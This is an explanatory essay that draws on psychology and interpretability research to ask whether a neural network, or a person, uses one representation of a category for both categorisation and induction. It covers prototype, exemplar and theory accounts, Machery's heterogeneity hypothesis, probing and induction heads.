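# What it means for a neural network to represent a concept, and whether categorisation and induction share one representation

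## Concepts, categorisation and induction

In psychology, a concept is the knowledge a person uses when thinking about a class of things. Someone's concept of dogs is roughly whatever comes to mind about dogs without effort. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained neural networks, often report that a network represents a concept, such as dogs or the colour red, because some part of its internal state responds when dogs or red things appear in the input. But people use their knowledge of dogs for more than recognising them. Psychologists disagree about whether a single stored representation supports all these uses, and neither answer can be assumed for a network.

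### Two uses of one category

Psychologists call a class of things in the world, such as dogs, a category. Categorisation is judging that something belongs to a category, as when someone sees a long, low animal with pointed ears and judges that it is a dog. Induction is what the same person does on reading that labradors, terriers and greyhounds all have a certain hormone and concluding that corgis probably have it too. Nobody can see a hormone, so the conclusion has to come from what the person already believes about dogs. *Précis of: Doing without Concepts* (Machery, 2009) describes induction as the capacity to conclude that the members of one category have a property because the members of another have it, and to judge how probable the conclusion is. When the inference runs from a category to one of its members (dogs have the hormone, so corgis do), it is usually called property inheritance.

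When people categorise an animal, they infer its category from some of its properties, and when they make an induction, they use its category to infer a property they don't yet know. A person can be better at one than the other. For example, many people can recognise a dog across a field but don't know what its blood contains. Still, it would be efficient for one body of knowledge to support both, and according to Machery, cognitive scientists often assume that it does.

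### What a person might store about dogs

The oldest proposal was that a concept is a definition. For example, the definition of a bachelor is an unmarried, eligible, male human, and people would categorise someone as a bachelor by checking whether he meets each of these conditions. According to Shea's (2024) encyclopedia entry, *Concepts*, psychologists dropped the idea because hardly any concepts have a satisfactory definition and experiments found no sign that people consult one when they categorise. Three other proposals took its place.

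A prototype is statistical knowledge about a category. A prototype for dogs would include the properties that most dogs have (four legs, fur, a tail) and those that help distinguish them from other animals, such as barking. A person compares the animal in the park with this summary. The usual models make the comparison linearly, so each shared property adds its own weight to a total, regardless of the others. A corgi's short legs lower its total slightly, but its other properties compensate. The person would reason about the hormone from how closely corgis resemble the typical dog.

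An exemplar is stored knowledge about one particular member of a category, such as Fido. On this view, knowledge of dogs is a collection of remembered dogs with no summary, and the animal in the park is categorised as a dog because it is similar to some of them. Exemplar models usually compute similarity non-linearly. If each property on which two animals differ multiplies their similarity by 0.2, a remembered dog that differs from the new animal in one property scores 0.2 and one that differs in two scores 0.04, so a single near match outweighs four looser ones. The inference that corgis have the hormone would draw on whichever remembered dogs they most resemble.

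In this literature, a theory is causal, functional or lawlike knowledge about a category, and it can be very modest. Someone's theory of dogs might be that dogs come from dogs, that something inside them makes them grow as they do, and that they bark to warn or to get attention. Such knowledge can outweigh appearances. Shea mentions the finding that children insist an animal born a skunk is still a skunk after it has come to look and behave like a cat. To judge whether other dogs have the hormone, a person with a theory would ask what it does. If it controls growth, common descent makes it likely in every breed, but if it is a response to a working dog's diet, a pet corgi may lack it.

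Prototype, exemplar and theory accounts can each explain some categorisation and some induction, so choosing among them does not settle whether the two share a representation. Shea reports that most researchers now accept a role for each. They disagree over whether the prototype, exemplars and theory of dogs are parts of one concept or, as Machery proposes in his heterogeneity hypothesis, several concepts.

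### Senses of the word "concept"

For Machery, a concept of dogs is a body of information about dogs, stored in long-term memory, that the processes behind most or all higher cognitive abilities use by default to make judgements about dogs. These abilities include categorisation, induction, planning and understanding sentences. Information is used by default when it comes to mind unprompted and is presumed relevant. Other knowledge, such as the fact that a dog called Laika went into orbit in 1957, comes to mind only when a task requires it.

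The words "most or all" make sharing across processes part of Machery's definition of a concept. He contrasts concepts with knowledge that only one kind of process can use, such as a speaker's implicit grasp of English syntax, which is used only to parse and produce sentences. If the knowledge people used to recognise dogs played no part in any other thinking about dogs, it would not count as a concept of dogs. By the same standard, an internal state of a network that only helped to sort photographs would not count as a concept. To call a network's internal state a concept in the psychologists' sense, a researcher needs evidence from more than one kind of task.

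Some psychologists deny that default knowledge exists. Lawrence Barsalou argued that people build a concept afresh in working memory each time, citing the way their judgements of what is typical shift with context. Machery replies that the shifts are moderate, since when people rate typicality twice, the two sets of ratings correlate at about 0.8 or higher. He also cites one of Barsalou's own experiments. People took about as long to confirm that skunks stink after reading about a skunk sitting under a willow as after reading about one stinking up the neighbourhood. But they were slower to confirm that one can walk on a roof when the preceding sentence had nothing to do with standing on it. This is decent evidence that people retrieve some knowledge by default, and equally that they don't retrieve all of it that way. Machery acknowledges that the line between a concept and background knowledge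 is blurry.

Philosophers of mind mostly mean something different by "concept" than psychologists do. For them, a concept of dogs is whatever enables a person to have beliefs, desires and similar attitudes about dogs. A person may need very little correct knowledge to have such a concept. In an example that Shea takes from the philosopher Tyler Burge, a man believes that arthritis occurs in muscles. Arthritis is a disease of the joints, so he is wrong, but his belief is still about arthritis, and so he must have the concept. Machery concludes that philosophers and psychologists are answering different questions and that much of their quarrel over concepts is empty.

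Shea avoids the ambiguity by using "concept" for a mental representation that refers to things in the world and "conception" for the information that goes with it. A single concept of dogs can then give access to a prototype, some exemplars and a theory. Someone can also have two concepts without realising that they refer to the same thing. Babylonian astronomers had one concept for the morning star and another for the evening star, and both referred to Venus.

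In interpretability, "concept" has its own sense. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across different contexts. Their examples include "a dog", but they also allow for units that have no human name. Their definition sets no conditions on long-term memory, default use or induction, so a network could easily have a concept of dogs in this sense but not in Machery's.

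### Activations, directions, vehicles and contents

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. At each layer, an input produces a list of numbers called activations. The words "corgi" and "teapot" produce different lists. A list of d numbers is a point in a d-dimensional space, and in a language model d is often in the thousands.

Many interpretability methods look for a direction in this space along which some information varies. If h(x) is the list of activations that input x produces and φ is a direction of length one, the projection φ · h(x) is calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. For example, in a toy three-dimensional space where the "dog" direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0), an input with activations (2, 1, 0) scores 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0. An input with activations (1, −1, 5) scores 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and its last entry has no effect because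 the direction's last entry is 0. If the direction represents "dog" as intended, inputs about dogs score high and others score near zero or below.

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that directions of this kind are good units for describing what networks represent. The projection of the activations onto a direction φ should measure roughly how strongly the information is present, and adding a multiple of φ to the activations should shift the network's behaviour in the corresponding way. In its strong form the hypothesis covers every concept, so that the activations are approximately a weighted sum of such directions, h(x) ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, with weights that depend on the input. Barez and colleagues consider the hypothesis a useful approximation in some settings rather than a law, since researchers have found representations that are not linear and some that spread over several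 interacting subspaces. Directions became popular because a single neuron often responds strongly to several seemingly unrelated things. Even when a direction changes behaviour, the network may hold the same information in other forms that nobody has yet found.

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the thing that does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. For the printed word "dog", the ink is the vehicle and dogs are the content. In a neural network, the vehicle is an internal state. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that interpretability papers use "feature" for both vehicle and content. The word can mean a direction in a network, or a curve or bridge in an image. Psychologists add to the confusion by calling fur and barking features of dogs. It is safer to use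 "feature" only for the internal component and to call fur and barking "properties".

Finding the part of a network that carries a representation (its vehicle) does not settle what it represents (its content). A direction on which photographs of dogs score high might represent dogs, dog-shaped things, or furry animals that live with people, and ordinary dog photographs would not distinguish these possibilities. Philosophers disagree about what does settle the content. The difference matters for induction because a toy dog is dog-shaped but has no hormones, so a fact about dogs' hormones should not be extended to everything dog-shaped.

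### Information present and information used

Suppose a researcher records a network's activations for a thousand pictures, half of them of dogs, and trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the activations whether a picture shows a dog. If the probe succeeds on new pictures, the activations contain information about whether a dog is present. Its success does not show whether later parts of the network use that information.

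In both brains and language models, information can be decodable from activity even when behaviour does not reflect it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from activity across broad parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicted how people categorised the object. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examines trials on which a model chose the wrong answer from a set of candidates. In one condition, a linear probe on the last layer's activations recovered the right answer on these trials with an accuracy of 0.739, about 37 times chance.

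To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers remove or alter it during the computation and see whether the output changes. One such intervention, amnesic probing, deletes the information a probe has found. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites the method's main result, that how well a probe performs need not reflect how much the information matters to behaviour. The paper also repeats a warning that the deletion must be complete and must not remove unrelated information. When researchers disable attention heads (the components of a language model that carry information from one position in the text to another), later components partly make up for the loss, as Hu and colleagues note, so an unchanged output does not prove that the disabled heads did nothing.

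Even a clean intervention shows only that the network uses a representation in the task the researcher measured. If altering a direction stops a network from labelling corgis as dogs, categorisation depends on that direction. The network's guess about the hormone may or may not depend on it too, and the only way to know is to test that guess under the same intervention.

### One representation or several

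A single representation may serve both categorisation and induction. The state that leads a network to classify a corgi as a dog would then also inform its guesses about a corgi's internal properties, so changing that state should change both judgements together. If the change makes the network classify corgis as cats, it should also make the network infer that corgis have the hormones of cats. That result would be much stronger evidence of a shared representation than finding that both judgements get worse, because blurring the picture would also make both worse, and the clear pixels are not the concept of a dog.

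Categorisation and induction might instead use separate representations. In that case, one intervention should impair the labelling of corgis without affecting the inference about hormones, and another should do the reverse. A good case needs both results, because if one task is harder, any damage will tend to impair it first.

The remaining possibility is that there are several representations of dogs, and that categorisation and induction each draw on more than one of them. A person might recognise most dogs by prototype and odd-looking ones by their likeness to a remembered pet, and might reason about hormones from a theory on one occasion and from resemblance on another. This is plausible for people but hard to test, because almost any mixture of joint and separate effects will fit it unless the researcher specifies beforehand which representation a given question should draw on.

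All three answers also depend on what counts as the same representation. It could mean the same content (the information in a concept), the same vehicle that carries it or the same process that uses it, which Machery lists as separate subjects of study. Representations can match in one of these respects and differ in another. A language model could carry the information that corgis are dogs in one direction at an early layer and in a different direction at a later one, so the content would be the same but the vehicle would change. A neuron that responds both to dogs and to something unrelated is a single vehicle with two contents. Categorisation could also compare an animal with a stored prototype while induction looked up a property in the same prototype, in which case the two would share a vehicle and content but use different processes.

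In language models, two different processes can produce the same copying behaviour. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, contain attention heads called induction heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes how these heads search the earlier text for a previous occurrence of the present token (a word or piece of a word), find what came after it, and make the model more likely to produce that again. The name is an analogy with inductive reasoning: B followed A before, so B will probably follow A now. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second set of heads that copy whole words or names at a time. They call these concept induction heads, but "concept" here means a lexical item such as "waxwing". When they disabled the token-level heads in Llama-2-7b, the model could no longer copy nonsense strings.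 Disabling the concept heads made it worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms. The model could still copy ordinary English words in both cases, because either set of heads can do it.

Copying by induction heads can be mistaken for induction about categories. Given the text "Dogs have the hormone. Corgis have", an induction head at the second "have" will raise the probability of whatever followed the first. The model can therefore complete the sentence correctly without using the fact that corgis are dogs. A simple check is to replace "Corgis" with "Teapots", since a model that predicts "the hormone" just as strongly is probably only copying.

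## Experiments on how people categorise and infer

Testing induction is awkward because people often know the answer already. Someone asked whether penguins lay eggs can remember that they do rather than infer it. Psychologists therefore prefer properties that participants have never heard of, such as a bone or an enzyme with an unfamiliar name. They usually present the problem as a short argument. The premise is that one or more categories have the property, and the conclusion is that another category has it. Participants judge how well the premise supports the conclusion. Han, Ransom and colleagues (2023) call these properties "blank" in *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models*, which tested both people and two GPT models on such arguments.

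People have no prior beliefs about a blank property, so their confidence in an inference about it has to come from what they believe about the categories. But in most experiments that use blank properties, participants don't categorise anything, so the results are only indirect evidence on whether categorisation and induction share knowledge. The few experiments that test both in the same people deserve more weight.

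### Similarity and coverage

In *Category-based induction*, Osherson, Wilkie and colleagues (1990) proposed a model to explain thirteen regularities in how people judge these arguments. Some are unsurprising, such as that people extend a property from robins and bluejays to sparrows more readily than to geese, and that they think robins support a conclusion about all birds better than penguins do. Others take more explaining, such as that people think hippos and hamsters together support a conclusion about all mammals better than hippos and rhinos do, presumably because two very different mammals are a better sample of mammals than two similar ones.

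The similarity-coverage model gives the strength of an argument from premise categories P₁, …, Pₙ to a conclusion category C as

strength = α · similarity(P₁, …, Pₙ; C) + (1 − α) · coverage(P₁, …, Pₙ; K)

Here K is the lowest-level category that includes all the premise categories and the conclusion category, C, and α is a weight between 0 and 1 that may vary from person to person. The similarity term is the similarity between C and the premise category most like it. Coverage is the average similarity between each member of K and the premise category most like that member. Coverage is high when most members of K resemble at least one premise category.

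Suppose there are only five kinds of bird, and the argument is from robins to sparrows. The birds' similarities to robins (all the values here are invented) are 1 for robins, 0.9 for sparrows, 0.5 for eagles, 0.4 for ducks and 0.2 for penguins. The lowest category that includes both robins and sparrows is birds, so coverage is the average of the five similarities, 0.6. With α at 0.5, the strength of the argument is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75.

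For the argument from robins to whales, K has to be animals. Suppose the only other animals are dogs, cows and trout, which each have a similarity to robins of 0.2, and bees and whales, which each have a similarity of 0.1. The ten values average 0.38, and the strength is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.38 = 0.24. The argument is weaker both because whales are not much like robins and because robins are a poor sample of animals.

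With the same numbers, the model also predicts a mistake that people make. If the conclusion is about all birds, the similarity term also becomes the average over all birds, so the argument from robins to all birds has a strength of 0.6. The argument from robins to penguins has a strength of only 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4. Logically, the first argument can't be stronger, because if all birds have the property then penguins have it. But people often judge that robins support a conclusion about all birds better than one about an odd bird such as the ostrich. Psychologists call this the inclusion fallacy.

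*Respects for Similarity* points out that most theories of categorisation also rely mainly on similarity. A robin's closeness to a bird prototype would explain both why it is easy to recognise as a bird and why it is a good starting point for inferences about birds. The model's success therefore fits the idea that categorisation and induction share one representation. I would not claim more than that, because Osherson and colleagues tested the model only on inferences.

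People may also use one kind of similarity to recognise things and another to make inferences. Evan Heit and Joshua Rubinstein found in 1994 that adults extended an anatomical property to hawks more readily from chickens than from tigers, but a feeding habit more readily from tigers than from chickens. No single fixed measure of similarity can explain both results, though one store of knowledge about hawks could if people used a different part of it for each question.

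### Penguins, robins and class inclusion

A person has to know that robins and sparrows are both birds to work out K, so the similarity-coverage model requires knowledge of category membership as well as similarity. Sloman (1998), in *Categorical Inference Is Not a Tree*, tested whether people use such knowledge when an inference depends on nothing else. One argument went from the premise that all electronic equipment has parts made of germanium to the conclusion that all stereos do. Anyone who accepts the premise, and accepts that stereos are electronic equipment, should be certain of the conclusion.

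Across five experiments, people did not apply this rule consistently. They tended to be more confident when the smaller category was more similar to the larger one. For example, people agree that penguins are birds, but when told that all birds have some unfamiliar property, they are less confident that penguins have it than that robins do. If they based the inference on the judgement "this is a bird", they would be equally confident about both, since they judge both to be birds. When Sloman stated the membership relation as an extra premise, people mostly did follow the rule, so they evidently understood it but did not apply it unprompted.

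An earlier model of Sloman's did not use category membership at all, so nothing in it records that penguins are birds. *A Relevance Theory of Induction* counts this feature-based model and the similarity-coverage model among the most influential models of induction. Sloman's model describes each category by a list of numbers, F, with one number for each property. The strength of an argument from a single premise category P to a conclusion category C is F(P) · F(C) / |F(C)|², or roughly the share of the conclusion category's properties that the premise category also has. Suppose the properties are having feathers, laying eggs, flying, singing and swimming. Birds in general and robins might both be (1, 1, 1, 1, 0), and penguins (1, 1, 0, 0, 1). The argument from birds to robins then scores 4/4 = 1, and the argument from birds to penguins scores 2/3.

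A single prototype could produce these results, so they don't show that people keep their knowledge of what is a bird apart from the knowledge they use for inference. Hampton's *Similarity and Categorization* defends the prototype theory, on which a category consists of everything sufficiently similar to its prototype. If the cut-off for birds were a similarity of 0.5, robins (at 1) and penguins (at 0.67) would both count as birds. People would then answer yes when asked whether each is a bird, but give different answers when asked how likely each is to have some property, because the scores differ. People also take longer to confirm that a penguin is a bird than that a robin is, as we would expect if judgements about membership and about properties relied on the same score.

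People's judgements of category membership can be as illogical as their inferences. *A demonstration of intransitivity in natural categories* cites fieldwork on folk classification in which people considered a scrub oak to be an oak and an oak to be a tree, but did not consider a scrub oak to be a tree. So categorisation, like inference, doesn't seem to work by looking up a stored hierarchy of classes.

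Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic (2012), in *Semantic Memory Redux*, tested more directly whether people reason through a stored hierarchy of categories. On the classic account, which Allan Collins and Ross Quillian proposed in 1969, people store "breathes" with animals and work out that canaries breathe by going from canaries to birds to animals, so each step should take time. Reaction times for familiar animals are hard to interpret, because people may have heard some of the facts more often than others. Murphy and colleagues therefore taught participants new material, including nested categories of artificial bugs. Reaction times fit step-by-step inference in only one of their four experiments, in which participants had memorised the hierarchy as pairs of category names. People can evidently store a hierarchy and reason through it, but they seem to avoid doing so when possible.

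Another reading of Sloman's result is that people took "all birds" to mean birds in general, as it often does in ordinary speech. People say that birds fly, for example, even though penguins don't. Someone who takes the premise that way is right to be less sure about penguins. On either reading, the result counts against the view that inference follows from a yes-or-no judgement of membership, but it does not favour separate representations over a single graded one. An experimenter could distinguish these possibilities by teaching people about a new, odd-looking bird, changing how typical it seemed, and checking whether the speed of categorising it and the strength of inferences about it changed together.

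### Children, labels and appearances

It is hard to test whether adults base inferences on similarity or on category membership, because things in the same category usually look alike. In *Categories and induction in young children*, Gelman and Markman (1986) showed children pictures in which the two conflicted. One set showed a flamingo, a bat, and a blackbird that looked much more like the bat. The experimenter called the flamingo and the blackbird "birds" and the bat a "bat". The experimenter then gave one fact about the flamingo and a different one about the bat, and asked which was true of the blackbird.

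Four-year-olds based their inferences on the shared category about 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Twenty adults did so 86% of the time, and rated their confidence at 5.8 on a seven-point scale. The children did not favour the shared category when asked about properties such as weight, which suggests that they had some idea of which properties members of a kind share. That idea would be a modest theory in the psychologists' sense, similar to the belief that an animal born a skunk remains one.

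However, the children never had to categorise the blackbird, because the experimenter told them what it was. Without the label, some might have called it a bat. The experiment is good evidence that category membership can guide a child's inferences even when appearances suggest otherwise, at least when an adult supplies the label. Gelman and Markman's triads did not test whether children also use the knowledge behind those inferences to recognise birds.

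Vladimir Sloutsky and Anna Fisher (2004), in *Induction and Categorization in Young Children*, explained the same behaviour without any knowledge of kinds. They proposed that a young child treats a label as one more property of the thing, like its colour or shape but with more weight. The similarity between two items is then

similarity = W^(1 − L) · S^(N − k)

where N is the number of visible properties, k is the number on which the items match, and L is 1 if their labels match and 0 if they don't. S and W lie between 0 and 1 and set the penalty for a visible mismatch and for a label mismatch. Like the exemplar models described earlier, this one multiplies penalties. The probability that a child will match the target with one item rather than another is that item's similarity to the target divided by the sum of both similarities, whether the question is about a hidden property or about which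 things go together.

Suppose the blackbird matches the bat on three of four visible properties and the flamingo on only one. Suppose also that each visible mismatch multiplies similarity by S = 0.5 and a label mismatch multiplies it by W = 0.1 (both values are invented). The flamingo's similarity to the blackbird is then 0.5³ = 0.125, and the bat's is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. A child would therefore choose the flamingo with probability 0.125/0.175, or about 71%. Without labels, the bat's similarity would be 0.5, and that probability would fall to 20%. So a rate like the one Gelman and Markman observed does not by itself show that children reason about kinds.

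Sloutsky and Fisher tested the model on four- and five-year-olds in six experiments. In four of them, the children judged similarity, inferred properties and categorised, with real and artificial labels, and the model predicted their choices in all three tasks. The other two tested memory. A child who infers a hidden property just from knowing that an animal is a cat has no reason to study its markings, so if children later recognise the individual pictures, they were probably comparing appearances. This evidence is a bit weak, because a child might look at the pictures for longer and remember them better whatever she based her answer on.

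Synonyms provide a better test of whether a label is just another property. Gelman and Markman ran a version in which the two members of a category had different names, such as "rabbit" and "bunny", and the children still favoured the shared category, which matching sounds cannot explain. But Fisher and colleagues later found that young children did this mainly with pairs of words they often hear together, so simple association could explain the result.

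Of these experiments, Sloutsky and Fisher's most directly support the view that categorisation and induction share a representation, because one formula predicts both in children of the same age. But the formula describes a process for comparing things in front of the child, which requires no stored knowledge of birds. Machery defines a concept as information in long-term memory, so under his definition two tasks could share this process without sharing a concept.

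A later experiment from the same group makes a shared representation look less likely. In *When Looks Are Everything*, four- and five-year-olds learned artificial animal-like categories in which appearance conflicted with membership. They readily learned what determined membership and used it to categorise, but when they had to extend a property, they ignored it and went by appearance. One would expect this pattern if categorisation and induction drew on different information. The same children did both tasks, so a difference between groups cannot explain it. The result is also hard to reconcile with the 2004 model, because the children's categorisation did not follow overall similarity.

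The main reason for caution is that the children had only just learned the categories. They may have treated the membership criterion as the rule of a game, unrelated to what the creatures were like inside. If so, the criterion was not part of their concept of the creatures, and a rule about a familiar category such as dogs might well have affected both categorisation and inference. Still, the experiment shows that a child can pass a categorisation test using information that she does not use for inference.

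### Learning by classifying and learning by inferring

The children in these experiments learned the categories first and used them afterwards. In *Category Learning by Inference and Classification*, Takashi Yamauchi and Arthur Markman (1998) asked whether the way adults practise with a category affects what they learn about it. They made two categories of geometric figures, which varied in size, shape, colour and position. Each category had four members, each with three values typical of its own category and one typical of the other.

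One group learned by classifying. They saw a figure, guessed its category and found out whether they were right. The other group learned by inferring. They saw a figure and its category label, with one of the figure's properties missing, and guessed the missing value. Afterwards both groups answered both kinds of question, including questions about figures they had not seen before.

People who had learned by inferring tended to answer from what was typical of each category, as if they had acquired a prototype, whereas the answers of people who had learned by classifying fitted better with memory for particular figures. The design of the tasks helps to explain this difference. Any one property indicates the right category for only three of the four members of each category, so a person who classifies by colour alone will get 75% right and must combine properties or memorise exceptions to do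 better. In the inference task, the experimenters never asked for the untypical value, so a person who had learned the typical values for each label could answer every question correctly while ignoring the rest of the figure.

That feature of the design also suggests a less interesting explanation. Mark Johansen and John Kruschke (2005), in *Category Representation for Classification and Feature Inference*, repeated the comparison and at first found the same pattern. When they varied which properties the inference learners had to guess, a prototype model no longer fitted the results, but a set of simple rules linking each label to individual properties did. On this account, the inference learners had learned rules such as "if it's an A, it's red", because the training rewarded them, and had not formed a general picture of the category.

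Both explanations imply that practising one use of a category may not produce the knowledge suited to the other. This favours separate representations, or at least several. But the experiment compared people who had practised different tasks for one session. Someone who has spent years both recognising dogs and guessing what they will do may have combined what she learned from each. The result is perhaps a greater concern for networks trained only to label photographs, because they have had only one kind of practice.

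### Tree experts

Undergraduates know little about most of the animals in these experiments, and may rely on similarity for that reason. Julia Proffitt, John Coley and Douglas Medin (2000), in *Expertise and Category-Based Induction*, tested landscapers, taxonomists and parks maintenance workers, who all knew a lot about trees. They described two new diseases that affected different trees, asked which disease would affect more other kinds of trees, and had the experts explain their choices. In a second experiment they asked which disease was more likely to affect all trees, and in a third they had the experts list the other trees they expected a disease to affect.

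Under the similarity-coverage model, the experts should have chosen the disease found in the more typical tree, or in the more varied pair of trees. But typicality and variety had little or no effect on their choices. They reasoned instead about how a disease might spread and which trees were likely to catch it. For instance, a widely planted tree gives a disease more chances to reach other trees, even if the tree is atypical. The experts also inferred that a disease found in one tree would affect others in the same family, such as other oaks, without considering how well the affected trees represented trees in general.

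One objection is that disease is not a blank property. Anyone who knows how diseases spread has a reason to think about contact and susceptibility, and an expert asked about an unfamiliar enzyme might rely on similarity instead. Non-experts also reason causally when the categories suggest a causal link. *A Relevance Theory of Induction* reports that people find the argument from carrots to rabbits stronger than the one from rabbits to carrots, although the similarity is the same in both directions. Rabbits eat carrots, so something in a carrot could easily end up in a rabbit.

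The experts' answers therefore show that people can use a theory for induction, but not whether they use the same theory for categorisation. Medin and colleagues had already compared the two in *Categorization and Reasoning among Tree Experts* (1997), where the same three kinds of expert sorted trees into groups and made inferences about them. Taxonomists' and maintenance workers' inferences followed their own groupings. Landscapers, however, sorted trees by their uses in landscaping but did not treat trees in the same group as likely to share biological properties.

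The taxonomists and maintenance workers seem to use one body of knowledge for both sorting and inference, while the landscapers seem to use at least two. Together with the evidence that people sometimes infer from similarity and sometimes from causes, this favours the view that people have several representations of a category and that the task affects which they use. Machery draws on evidence of this kind to support that view. But sorting trees into groups is different from recognising a tree. A landscaper who groups an oak with other good shade trees may still recognise it as an oak by its leaves and acorns, and use what she knows about oaks to predict which diseases it will get.

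## Machery's argument that one category has several concepts

Machery's view is consistent with the finding that taxonomists, landscapers and undergraduates reason about trees in different ways. In *Doing without Concepts* (2009), he argues that a person typically has several concepts of the same category, and that these concepts have little in common. From this he concludes that psychologists should stop using the word "concept". That conclusion has met a lot of opposition, but one can reject it and still accept that people have several concepts of a category, which matters more for whether categorisation and induction share a representation.

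### The received view and its rival

Machery argues against what he calls the received view, the assumption that concepts in general share many properties that psychologists can discover, so one theory should cover them all. People who hold this view can accept that concepts of animals differ from concepts of tools, but they expect people to learn and store both in much the same way.

The received view explains how psychologists have argued since the 1970s. Supporters of exemplars looked for results that exemplar models explain and prototype models don't, and counted those results against prototypes. But if people have both prototypes and exemplars, each theory will explain some experiments and not others, and a result that prototypes can't explain shows only that people weren't using a prototype in that experiment.

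Machery's alternative, the heterogeneity hypothesis, is that for most categories, substances and types of event, a person has at least a prototype, a set of exemplars and a theory, each of which is a separate concept. The three contain different kinds of knowledge and take part in different kinds of computation, and people probably acquire them in different ways. All three are bodies of knowledge in long-term memory, but Machery argues that this similarity is not a discovery, because he used those properties to define concepts.

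Machery claims that people's knowledge of what dogs are typically like, their memories of particular dogs and their idea of what makes dogs behave as they do all come to mind by default, and that each is often used in a process of its own. Hardly anyone denies that people have these three bodies of knowledge. The philosopher Georges Rey took Machery to be claiming only that, but Machery says Rey misread him.

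On Machery's view, people have several ways of categorising and several ways of making inductions, and each kind of concept can serve both, so he does not assign one concept to categorisation and another to induction. Suppose a person with three concepts of water is looking at a jug of liquid, and has heard that the water in a nearby lake contains an unfamiliar compound.

| Concept of water | Is the liquid in the jug water? | Does it contain the compound? |
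|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Yes, because it is clear and drinkable and came from a tap | Probably, if the lake water and the liquid in the jug are both close to typical water |
| Exemplars | Yes, because it is just like the water she drank yesterday | Probably, if it is like the water she remembers from the lake |
| Theory | Yes, because it consists of H₂O | Probably, if the compound forms whenever H₂O meets air |

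If Machery is right, each of a person's concepts of water serves both categorisation and induction, but she may still use one concept to categorise a liquid as water and another to make an inference about it. Losing one of these concepts, such as her theory of water, should then impair some of her categorisations and some of her inductions and leave the rest intact, rather than impair only one of the two abilities.

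Machery makes one exception to his rule that separate processes use prototypes, exemplars and theories. He thinks a single process uses all three when people combine familiar concepts to understand a new phrase. To understand "apartment dog", for example, they may think of a typical dog, remember a neighbour's terrier, and reason that an animal in a small flat should not need much exercise. I think this exception weakens his argument more than he admits. If one process can use all three kinds of knowledge to combine concepts, one process might also use them to categorise, so signs of all three in categorisation would not show that several processes were at work.

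### The evidence for several kinds of concept

Machery's main evidence comes from comparing experiments. If some conditions lead people to use only one kind of concept, different models should fit the results of different experiments. In induction, similarity explains many judgements well, but the tree experts relied on causes. For categorisation, he cites work suggesting that reasoning aloud leads people to rely on theories, and that people rely on exemplars when the members of a category seem to have little in common.

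He would also expect signs of conflict. If a prototype process and a theory process both start when someone sees a whale, the first may classify it as a fish and the second as a mammal. The person should then answer more slowly than she would about a trout, where the two processes agree, and should be more likely to change her answer when asked again. Psychologists have often used such slow responses to argue that a task involves two processes.

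A third kind of evidence could come from dissociations, in which brain damage or an experimental manipulation impairs one way of categorising and spares another. Machery accepts such evidence but acknowledges that its legitimacy is controversial. *Defending the concept of "concepts"* (2010), a commentary on his book, rejects dissociations as evidence for different kinds of concept and points to interactions between the kinds.

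A single store of knowledge can behave like a prototype in one experiment and like a set of exemplars in another. Vicente and Martínez Manrique, in *The big concepts paper*, discuss one such model, the Varying Abstraction Framework. It divides the known members of a category into groups, averages each group, and compares new things with the averages. Suppose someone remembers four dogs that weigh 4, 6, 30 and 40 kg. With all four in one group, the average is 20 kg, and a new 20 kg dog matches it exactly. With the small dogs in one group and the large dogs in another, the averages are 5 and 35 kg, and the new dog is 15 kg from both. With each dog in its own group, the model is an ordinary exemplar model. The context determines how finely the model divides the category, so evidence of prototypes in one task and exemplars in another does not establish that people have two kinds of concept.

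Virtel suggests in *A Response to Machery's Response* that even theories, which might seem easier to separate from the other two, may just be prototypes with some causal information added. The same processes could then use both. Machery replied in the discussion below that piece that similarity matters when people use prototypes but not when they use theories. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini answered that this depends on how one measures similarity, because a measure that included causal information might explain everything.

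The weakness of Piccinini's answer is that one can describe almost any judgement as a judgement of similarity, given enough freedom to choose what goes into the measure. Similarity also makes it hard to explain why people infer more readily from carrots to rabbits than from rabbits to carrots, unless the measure itself is asymmetric. Still, Machery conceded in the same exchange that he had underestimated how difficult it is to show what kind of process people are using. He continues to think that the evidence as a whole favours distinct processes.

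Another weakness is that the hypothesis doesn't say when people will use which concept. According to Machery, psychologists have done no systematic work on what triggers each process, or on how the mind chooses between the processes' answers when several run at once. He criticises other multi-process theories for leaving these questions open, which lets them explain results after the fact. The same criticism applies to his own hypothesis until someone answers these questions.

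### Two tests, applied to water and tomatoes

Even if people use both a prototype and a theory of water, these could be two concepts or two parts of one. Machery proposes two tests to decide between these, connection and coordination. If two pieces of knowledge fail either test, they belong to different concepts. The tests apply only within one person, because he doubts that psychology needs a criterion for when two people have the same concept.

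Under the connection test, two pieces of knowledge are connected if retrieving one makes it easier to retrieve and use the other. Suppose a woman believes that water is typically transparent and that it consists of H₂O. She classifies a liquid as water because it is transparent. If this makes it easier for her to conclude that the liquid consists of H₂O, the two beliefs are connected. If the belief about H₂O is no easier to bring to mind than before, she has two concepts of water.

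Vicente and Martínez Manrique believe that people's prototypes and theories generally pass the connection test. Someone on a beach may recognise an animal as a bird because it looks like one, and then infer from what she knows about seabirds that it probably eats fish. This example starts with a categorisation and ends with an inference, so the test is closely related to whether the two share a representation. Their view seems right, but it doesn't establish that a prototype and a theory belong to the same concept, because one piece of knowledge can make another easier to retrieve without being part of the same concept. Hearing the word "car", for example, can make "bus" easier to recognise, though the two words express different concepts.

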